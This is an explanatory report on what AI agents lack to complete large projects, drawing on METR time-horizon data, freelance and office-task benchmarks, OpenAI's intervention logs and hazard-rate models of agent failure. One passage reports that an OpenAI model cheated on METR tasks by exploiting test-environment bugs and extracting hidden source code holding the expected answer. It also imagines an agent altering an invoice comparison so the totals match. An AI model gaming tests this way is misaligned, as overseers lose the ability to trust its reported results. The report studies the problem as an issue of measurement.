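# What AI agents still lack to finish large projects on their own

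## What does finishing a large task take, and what do people and firms bring to it?

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) that works towards a goal by using tools, reading the results and choosing the next action. In 2026 agents finish many jobs that take a skilled person several hours, such as finding a fault in a program. On most larger projects, a person still steps in along the way, corrects the result or decides what comes next. It is not yet clear why. Agents may be poor at repairing their mistakes, they may lack lasting memory, independent checking or a workable way to divide the work, or they may misjudge what to do. There is also a case that the gap is small or closing, or that people describe it wrongly.

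Moving a company's billing system to new software is a common large task. This section uses the example of a fictional internet provider with 40,000 customers making this move.

The project starts when the finance director mentions in a meeting wanting to be off the old system before its licence runs out in April. The project lead, an analyst with six years at the company, cannot start from that because she does not know whether unpaid invoices move across or stay behind, or whether customers keep prices that the company no longer offers. She spends three weeks asking. Then she lists what the old system does and finds that some of it is in no manual. A clerk mentions over lunch that every January he enters by hand a ten per cent discount for 900 customers whom the company took over from a rival.

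Her team then matches each field in the old database to one in the new, converts the data, runs both systems side by side and compares the invoices. In the second month the totals agree to within about 0.2%, which looks fine, but she still reads through the mismatches. Nearly all of them belong to accounts with the same prefix. These are the 900 accounts, and the conversion left out their discount. The team repairs the conversion, repeats the comparison, switches over on a weekend and answers angry calls for a month. The finance director signs the acceptance form in June, after the licence has been extended.

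Most of what the analyst contributed would not appear on a project plan. She remembered a lunchtime remark from eleven weeks earlier that explained a number. She also learned as she worked. The first batch of data took a week to convert, but the fourth took a day because she had learned how the old system stored dates, and she will still know this on her next project. She distrusted a total that looked good enough. When the request could be read two ways, she asked which was meant instead of picking one.

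The company provided things that no single employee could. Its contract archive shows that the discount runs until 2029, although everyone who negotiated it has left. An accountant who had not worked on the conversion checked the totals. A tax specialist and a database engineer each did work that the analyst could not do. The finance director is responsible for wrong invoices, so she had both a reason and the authority to stop the switch.

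Research on real projects points to some of the same needs. In a summary of their 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done*, Flyvbjerg and Gardner credit Heathrow Terminal 5's opening on time and on budget to its team, in which workers felt free to speak up when something had gone wrong, though this is their interpretation of a single case. The clerk was the end user in the billing project, and Alexander Budzier, a project researcher at Oxford, lists failure to involve end users as an early sign of trouble, along with unfilled key roles, in the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026).

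A project can still fail after it has been accepted. Budzier also describes a German supermarket chain that spent half a billion euros on an accounting system. The system went live on time and won industry awards, but fifteen months later a new chief executive wrote it off because it did not fit the business.

### The same project in the hands of an agent

A language model only produces text. To work on a billing system, it needs a harness (also called a scaffold), the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tools, stores its notes and starts or stops it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness works in Codex, OpenAI's agent for software work. The harness builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on permissions and a description of the working directory, followed by the user's request. The model responds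 with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a query on the old customer table. The harness runs the query, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model.

This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model writes a message without a tool call, such as a report that the customer table is now in the new system. The harness treats that message as the end of the turn, but nothing in the basic cycle confirms that the job is done. One attempt at a task is called a run, and the ordered record of its actions and results is called a trajectory.

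Every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can take into account at once, which limits how long the prompt can grow. The window is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has to hold the model's output as well as its input. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces the history with something much shorter, a step called compaction. In an early version of Codex, Bolin writes, users had to trigger compaction, and the model wrote an ordinary summary. Codex now compacts the history automatically, and part of the replacement is an encrypted item that people cannot read. Vaughan (2026), in *Scroll*, a blog post on Codex, points out that whatever the summary leaves out is no longer in the agent's working material. If the January discount appeared in one line of a query result in the second hour and the summary omitted it, the discount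 no longer appears anywhere in the prompt by the thirtieth hour.

It is tempting to conclude that a larger context window would solve the problem. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, argue that this confuses three separate properties:

| Property | What it belongs to | In the billing project |
|---|---|---|
| How many actions and decisions the work requires | The task | Thousands, whoever does it |
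| How much text can be in view at once | The model | Perhaps the customer contracts, perhaps only a sample |
| What remains available later, including in a new session | The whole system | Whether Monday's session starts with Friday's findings |

Task length, context window size and lasting memory can vary independently. An agent with a small context window can get through thousands of steps if its harness keeps summarising earlier work, though the summaries may lose details. An agent with a huge window may still start every session with no memory of earlier ones. A program that stores a customer's preferred invoice format has lasting memory even if it never performs a long task. Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, repeats an analogy from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which compares working without lasting memory to a project staffed by engineers in shifts, each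 arriving with no memory of the shift before. The usual remedy is to keep a plan and a progress log in files outside the model, which the agent reads at the start of each session.

Agents are often measured by their time horizon, which is distinct from each of these properties. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would work on it, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

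### How often people and firms succeed

The invented billing project was two months late, but it would be unfair to hold agents to a standard that companies do not meet. The best-known figures come from Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen. By his and Gardner's count, nearly 48% of big projects finish on budget, 8.5% finish on budget and on time, and 0.5% also deliver the benefits their planners promised.

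These shares come from a sample of more than 16,000 projects in over twenty fields and 136 countries, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a review of the book. The projects go back to 1910 and range from Olympic Games to nuclear power plants. Some are private, and the WSJ's *'How Big Things Get Done' Review* (2023) notes that businesses misjudge costs as readily as governments do. Budzier, a longtime co-author of Flyvbjerg's, now has data on more than 22,000 projects and gives almost the same shares: 50%, 8% and 0.5%.

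The figures for software matter more here, because a billing migration has little in common with a nuclear plant. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects that ended between 2002 and 2014, with both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, and projects came in under budget about as often as over. The mean project cost 1.8 times its estimate, because a minority of projects had very large overruns. In 495 projects the final cost was more than double the estimate, and one project with a budget of $1,500 ended up costing $425,000.

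Beyond the doubling point, the overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values become rare only slowly. With the paper's estimated exponent of 2.3, each further doubling of the cost ratio cuts the number of projects above that ratio by a factor of only about 2.5. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the cause is dependence between components, since a fault in one can set off a chain of faults in others. They show in a simulation that such dependence could produce this pattern, but not that it caused the actual overruns.

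The IT sample probably makes firms look better than they are. It leaves out cancelled projects, and only 29 of the 367 firms contacted agreed to take part, presumably those with better results. Chapman (2024), in *Project delivery performance*, raises the opposite concern, that Flyvbjerg's figures make projects look worse than they are. He repeats a complaint that Flyvbjerg's databases are not open to checking, and he reports better results from public records on all 138 major English road schemes completed between 2001 and 2016. The typical scheme ran 2.4% over budget, and 93% of those with an assessment brought benefits at least equal to their cost.

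Chapman and Flyvbjerg disagree less than they seem to. Chapman finds 42% of schemes on or under budget, slightly worse than Flyvbjerg's 48%. They differ on benefits, but there they measure different things, since a road can repay its cost and still fall short of what its planners promised. Chapman also concedes that one English agency may not be typical.

The 0.5% figure is therefore a poor comparison for an agent's success rate. It measures projects against promises that people made before the start, whereas a test of an agent usually depends on whether the finished work is acceptable. The billing project misses its original promises but still delivers acceptable work. The base rates do show that delays, wrong assumptions and mistakes are normal in human projects, so finding them in an agent's run does not show that the agent lacks something people have. The more telling comparison is of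 end-to-end completion, which means delivering the finished, acceptable result from the original brief without human help.

An intervention, as counted here, happens only when a person has to correct, redirect or unblock the agent during the task. An agent that asks its client a sensible question is doing the job properly, just as the analyst was when she spent three weeks putting questions to the finance director.

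### What would show that a mechanism is missing

Suppose an agent does the billing migration and 900 customers get the wrong invoice. Researchers have three ways to find out what was lacking, and each can mislead.

Readers can disagree about why a run failed even when they use the obvious method, which is to read the trajectory for the first mistake, the earliest step that was wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point. For example, a summary may have dropped the line about the discount, and the agent may then have accepted a 0.2% difference and never asked the clerk. A reader who cares about memory will blame the summary and one who cares about checking will blame the comparison, and both will be describing the run correctly. Reading only failed runs makes the cause even harder to identify, because successful runs may contain just as many dropped details that happened not to matter.

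Still, a pass or fail result alone is even less informative. Chen and colleagues find across the literature that it becomes less informative as tasks get longer, which is why researchers now score individual steps. They warn that if developers train agents on step scores and evaluators grade them on similar ones, both may share a wrong idea of what counts as progress.

A cleaner method is to add or remove the suspected mechanism and see whether results change. Vaughan reports an example from Lin and colleagues at Alibaba and Columbia University, whose Scroll system keeps an agent's full history in searchable form instead of summarizing it. The gain on the hardest long-task benchmarks was 37.4 percentage points. This is good evidence that the summaries were losing something useful, but weaker evidence that memory is what keeps agents from finishing a billing system, since benchmarks where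 a searchable history helps this much are likely to be ones where success depends on old details. Adding a mechanism also tends to involve other changes, such as different prompts or more calls to the model, and the next model may not need the mechanism. Chen and colleagues list how to divide credit between model and harness among the field's main unsolved measurement problems.

The remaining method is to log where people step in during real work, as OpenAI does with its own researchers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in September 2026, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention. According to the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as summarised in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial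 ya completan casi la* (2026), the estimated rate of success without human help rose between March and October from 13% to 35% on tasks of that length, and from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours. Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents managed 79% of the jobs that consisted of monitoring a training run, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models.

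These logs come from real work, but it is easy to read too much into them. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may reflect which tasks researchers chose to hand over. The remaining 75% of the coding jobs presumably include some that an agent finished after one hint from a person, though *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) presents them all as failures. Work that an agent completes without help can still be poor. Infobae reports that some of OpenAI's researchers described agents' output as slop that needs close review before anyone builds on it.

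A log of interventions also starts only after somebody has decided what the task is. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In the billing project, if a manager had already known about the January discount and written it into the brief, that would have been the most valuable help in the whole job, but it would not have been logged as an intervention.

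## How large a task can agents finish today?

The best-known answer comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, mostly on software work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon, because it was unclear what scores on AI tests meant for the real world. Most people can picture a job that takes four hours more easily than they can interpret a score of 70% on questions they haven't seen. METR's tests, like OpenAI's logs of interventions, begin only after somebody has written the task down.

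METR needs to know how long each task takes a person before it can place a model on this scale. For most tasks, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do them as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours average to two hours.

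That average excludes failed human attempts. People sometimes fail at these tasks too, so a 50% horizon of two hours does not mean that the model is half as reliable as a person. If the people who fail are mostly the slower workers, the recorded times for hard tasks are also too short. METR thinks its times are more likely too long, because the contractors, whom it compares to new hires, know much less about the task than someone who does equivalent work every day.

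METR then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. One way to write it is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds 80% of the time when (t / h)^b equals one quarter. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, so a model that completes 16-hour tasks half the time completes only 4-hour tasks with 80% reliability.

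The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can keep running. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of completing a particular task at the horizon can be much higher or lower. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

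When METR released its current set of tasks in January 2026, it published these values:

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

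On these figures, the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, came out in February with a horizon of about 12 hours, which surprised even people who follow the numbers closely. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says its author had forecast a month before the release that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 15 hours as a low estimate. The author does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

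### Where METR's scale runs out

METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives the model's horizon as at least 16 hours.

The suite has too few long tasks. Of its 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of those; the other 26 times are estimates. A model's failures on long tasks show where its curve drops below 50%. If a model completes nearly every task in the suite, its curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond the longest tasks, at a point that depends mostly on the assumptions behind the fit.

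Such choices have already changed METR's results. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The values in the table predate that correction. Changing the tasks and the software that runs them had a larger effect, raising GPT-5's horizon by 55% from 2 hours 18 minutes on the previous suite.

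Cheating made the next measurement even less reliable. The horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, ranged from 11.3 hours when METR counted runs with cheating as failures to over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

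The lower figure is more useful to anyone who wants work done, because an agent that alters the invoice comparison to make the totals match has not moved the billing. But the lower figure may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of the tasks where it took a shortcut honestly if no shortcut had been available.

METR has since broadened its tests. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten working days, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly and an exercise in judging conceptual arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives new results for public models. The update adds open-ended tasks and others that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's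 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

### Freelance projects

METR's suite is mostly software work that a program can score, while the Remote Labor Index uses work that clients paid freelancers to do, most of it visual. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the index from 240 projects in 23 fields, which represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the average project took 29 hours and cost the client about $600. One client wanted a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations, and another wanted "Singing in the Rain"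 arranged for a particular set of instruments.

An agent receives the client's brief and files and has up to 24 hours on a Linux desktop with more than thirty professional programs. Human judges compare its deliverable with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would consider it at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects where they decide that it is. The judges are still human because an automated judge badly overrated the newer models.

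When the index came out, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5.

Some of that rise comes from better test conditions. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software installed. But those restrictions were gone by the time Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 4%, so they cannot explain the later climb to 15.8%. The most recent runs also added a second agent that criticises the work before delivery, and Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two models. The Center for AI Safety raised the budget because Fable 5 costs more per token. It set the budgets high enough that agents would rarely reach them.

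At a rate of 15.8%, about five projects in six still fall below the professional's standard. In one project, the client wants the emerald-cut stone in a 3D model of an engagement ring replaced with a marquise cut, a pointed oval. Fable 5's ring is far better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone are crudely rounded, and a client would not accept it as finished. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a malformed, untextured shape.

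Success on the index stays flat or rises slightly as tasks take humans longer, which is the hardest result to reconcile with the idea of a time horizon. METR's method defines the horizon as the task length at which success falls to 50%, so a flat line at 16% gives no horizon. If success rises with task length, the idea of a maximum length is even harder to apply.

The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI when the work is this varied. In minutes, current models finish some digital art and coding tasks that would take a person hours, yet they cannot transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. Scores that Brand and Burnham collected on other tests from February 2026 fit this explanation. Those tests include GDPval, OpenAI's set of tasks from 44 occupations, and APEX-Agents, a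 set from the company Mercor.

| Test | Kind of work | Average human time | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing | 7 hours | 74% |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly multimedia | 29 hours | 4% |

The shortest tasks do not have the highest score, but the comparison is rough because the tests differ in scoring and task design. GDPval counts a tie with the professional as a success, while APEX-Agents uses tasks deliberately made hard for models.

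Length could still matter within one kind of work. A weak effect would be hard to see on the Remote Labor Index because agents still fail most projects of every length. METR does not claim that its horizon applies to every kind of work. It has found similar exponential growth in other fields but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. It therefore makes much more sense to give each kind of work its own horizon than to give one for all tasks. A billing migration includes programming, interviews and legal questions, so a long horizon in programming is weak evidence that an agent could finish it.

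### A day's errands on a computer

Task length does seem to matter in office work that involves several programs. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 such tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In a typical example, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a tutorial, working out the amount from messy receipts, and tracing the order through an email account and a bank. An employee detail missing from the form appears only in an earlier report. A new email changes the task while the agent works, and two records disagree in a way that only the user can resolve.

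The test scores the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Claude Opus 4.8 did best in the original evaluation, fully completing 20.6% of tasks with an average partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 levelled off near 13% of tasks fully completed, while using far fewer tokens. On an earlier version of the test, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes, the same Claude model scores 83.5%.

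On the longest workflows, completion rates fall towards zero while partial scores remain high, so agents apparently do much of the job but leave some of it unfinished or wrong. Partly correct work can be useless, since an employer will not pay an expense claim that is 55% correct. The time a task takes a person is also an imperfect guide to whether agents can finish it, because they often fail tasks that people find easy.

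*OSWORLD 2.0* attributes little of this to trouble with clicking, typing or programming. The agents lose track of constraints given at the start, miss information that arrives while they are working, guess when they should ask the user, and skip the final check. They struggle most when the task depends on something unstated that they have to reconstruct from other records, like the employee detail in the old report.

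The project lead in the billing example avoided these mistakes, but the score does not measure how often they would happen in an ordinary office. The test deliberately uses tasks that contain such difficulties because earlier tests had too few of them. Trained annotators, rather than practitioners in each field, devised about 90% of the tasks, drawing on tutorials, online discussions and their own work.

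### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's figures come from requests that its researchers made for their own purposes, so they avoid the problem of invented tasks. They are also much lower than those in METR's chart. According to Infobae, agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October 2026, whereas in February METR had already credited a model with 50% success on 12-hour tasks.

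OpenAI reports these numbers about its own products, and no outsider has publicly checked them. For the September report, OpenAI used an agent to classify sessions by how long the work would have taken a person and whether it succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions where the outcome was uncertain. This could raise or lower the success rate, but open-ended work is presumably harder to classify and so more likely to be missing.

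The September and November figures also measure different things. In September, a task could count as a success even if a person had stepped in, whereas the November rates cover only work that agents finished without intervention, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The two sets of figures therefore shouldn't be combined into one trend.

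The kind of work makes a large difference, as it does on the other tests:

| Work that OpenAI's researchers handed to agents | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that serve models | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and training environments come from ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). TechRadar gives broader categories for August to October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Part of the spread may reflect task length, since answering a question usually takes less time than building a training environment. But monitoring a run or answering a question also leaves the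 company's systems largely unchanged, whereas new code for serving models has to work with everything that already depends on them.

Researchers have almost certainly changed the mix of tasks they delegate, which OpenAI names as a possible reason for part of the improvement since March. The median researcher's agents used a little over $600 of computing a day in mid-August, at OpenAI's list prices, and about $2,400 a day in October. The rates understate the progress if people first delegated jobs they expected agents to manage and later added harder ones, but overstate it if people learned which jobs to keep for themselves. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of the problem, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

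In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from the company data that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Projections based on METR's chart give horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

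That comparison is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. Naam compares the company data with horizons that he projects from a general index of model ability, not ones METR has measured. He also notes that an expert may be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers behind METR's human times, so a ten-hour task on METR's scale might take an OpenAI researcher who knows the code one hour. Even adjusting for the full factor of ten would leave a gap of three to four times.

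Some of the rest probably comes from how clean METR's tasks are. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when it judges their work as a whole instead of with an automatic test. A program can pass every test and still contain code that colleagues wouldn't want to maintain.

### From finished tasks to whole jobs

In an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham argue that passing every project on the Remote Labor Index would not show that an agent could do a freelancer's or an office worker's whole job. On that test, as on GDPval and APEX-Agents, the agent gets one fixed request, works alone and hands in one set of files. It does not have to draw out what the client wants, respond to feedback on a first draft, or consider company policies or strategy.

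GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also give agents the information a task requires and leave out the rest. Before a billing migration could be used in such a test, someone would have to decide what happens to unpaid invoices and which old prices to keep, decisions that took the project lead three weeks.

The argument is weaker for some kinds of work than for others. Brand and Burnham concede that a short, complete brief is fairly realistic for freelance projects, where the worker usually has little background anyway. APEX-Agents at least mixes the relevant files with half-finished and unrelated ones. *OSWORLD 2.0*, which appeared after their analysis, goes further by including a simulated user and messages that arrive halfway through. But its tasks are still separate, each would take a typical user a few hours at most, and no colleague has to work with the result afterwards.

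Brand and Burnham do expect agents to become more useful in practice as they improve on these tests. They think agents with high scores would change office jobs much as coding agents have changed programming, with workers spending less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking results. OpenAI's September data seem to show an early form of this shift. Researchers' use of agents grew in every category of research work between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output.

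## Do long tasks fail because small errors add up?

On METR's tests, agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. One simple explanation is that a longer task offers more chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent of each other, and a single wrong step ruins the job. Its chance of finishing a job of n steps is then

success = p^n

If an agent has an independent 99% chance of getting each step right, and any error makes the whole task fail, it completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time, a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about 0.004% of the time. A billing migration takes thousands of steps, so under these assumptions the agent would almost never complete one. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk to argue that models that write one token after another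 are doomed.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same arithmetic. An agent with accuracy p per step can complete ln(s) / ln(p) steps at success rate s. At a 50% success rate, an agent with 99% accuracy per step can complete about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% can complete about 693. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, even though the agent can now finish jobs ten times as long. Slow progress on short tests is therefore compatible with exponential growth in METR's horizons.

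### A half-life for agents

Real tasks do not come divided into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids the problem by counting in human working time. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines as radioactive material decays:

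success = (1/2)^(t / h)

As in METR's formula, t is the time the task takes a human and h is the 50% horizon, which here is also the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The formula also predicts horizons for other success rates. Success is 80% when t / h equals log2(1/0.8), or about 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% and 99% horizons should be about a seventh and a seventieth of it. When Ord wrote, METR's best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio, 0.25, was close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise in the data. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed,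 and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Most newer models have a lower ratio. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted curves to METR's public data with a slightly different method from METR's own. The slopes of those curves imply these ratios:

| Model | 50% horizon in Zhao's fit | 80% horizon divided by 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3 hours 8 minutes | 0.22 |
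| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 hours 38 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 4 hours 1 minute | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 54 minutes | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 7 hours 45 minutes | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 4 minutes | 0.10 |
| Any model with a constant failure rate | Any | 0.32 |

With a constant failure rate, Claude Opus 4.6 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about three and a half hours. On the fitted curve, its success rate drops to 80% on tasks of little more than one hour.

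Some of this difference comes from the way METR fits its curve, which assumes near-certain success on very short tasks. Agents occasionally fail such tasks, and a few of these failures flatten the whole curve. METR recalculated the result for Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the recalculation only added successes. Errors in the human task times also lower 80% horizons. METR estimates that only 80% of individual times are within a factor of about three of the true length.

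Under the alternative curves METR considers reasonable, recent models' 50% horizons are up to 35% shorter and their 80% horizons up to 100% longer. If both extremes applied to Claude Opus 4.6, the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon would roughly triple to 0.3, close to what Ord predicted, but METR does not report that both occur on the same curve. METR also found that one slope shared by all models predicts results on unseen tasks better than a separate slope for each, so the last column of the table is a poor basis for ranking the models.

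### Do agents become more reliable as they go?

Taken at face value, a flat curve suggests that an agent is most likely to fail early, and that one that has survived the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton (2026) tested this idea with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machines wear out:

success = exp(−(t / s)^k)

The parameter s sets the time scale, and k sets how the failure rate changes during the task. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest, and 0.37 for people.

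These results persuaded Ord to withdraw his hypothesis. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, he concludes that agents' failure rates probably fall during a task, and that an important gap remains between agents and people. He had already noticed that people did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded on more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. Hamilton interprets this as a sign that people are better at correcting errors.

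However, the Weibull curve does not fit the data better than METR's. Hamilton compared them on 14 models, and each curve fitted seven better. Their predictions are similar in the middle of the range but very different at high reliability. For Claude Opus 4.6, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, whereas METR's type of curve with Zhao's slope gives about 20 seconds. Ord notes that the Weibull curve can put the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve predicts. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

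### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

A curve can also be flat because it combines tasks of unequal difficulty. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 1 hour, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 50 hours. Average success is then

success = ½ × (1/2)^t + ½ × (1/2)^(t / 50)

with t in hours. This reaches 50% at about 4 hours 10 minutes and 80% at about 43 minutes. The ratio is 0.17, the same as GPT-5's in the table, although the agent never repairs anything and its failure rate is constant in every task. Among eight-hour tasks, it completes about 90% of the easy ones and 0.4% of the hard ones. The failure rate seems to fall with length only because nearly all the long tasks that the agent completes are easy ones.

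Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. It could also explain the human curve, which combines people of different ability. Zhao shows that the curve alone can never rule it out. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, some mixture of constant failure rates reproduces METR's curve exactly, and so does some mixture of rates that rise during each task.

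METR's tasks differ in more than length. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, only 14 tasks in the data behind METR's chart took between one and four hours. A comment on another LessWrong post, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, says the tasks of two to four hours are mostly about cybersecurity. A model weak at cybersecurity would therefore look weak at tasks of that length.

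Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the failure rate changes during the task. If the rate is constant, succeeding in two separate runs is as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long, because both probabilities are the square of the chance of succeeding in one run. This remains true when easy and hard tasks are averaged together. Requiring two successes would be like making the task more than twice as long if the failure rate fell during the task, and less than twice as long if it rose.

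Zhao estimates the factor for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 1.9. For nine of the ten models with horizons above roughly 100 minutes, the whole interval lies below 2. This is some evidence against Ord's revised view and is consistent with a failure rate that rises during a task, as it would if errors led to further errors. But it is also consistent with tasks becoming harder for agents faster than the time humans need for them increases, and Zhao concedes that METR's data cannot distinguish the two explanations. Distinguishing them would require data on the same task at several lengths.

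The estimate is also sensitive to which tasks are included. When Zhao uses only tasks that people were timed completing, none of the ten intervals lies entirely below 2. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, though Zhao checked the proofs and results. The reasoning about two runs is easy to check by hand, but the estimates depend on many choices about the data.

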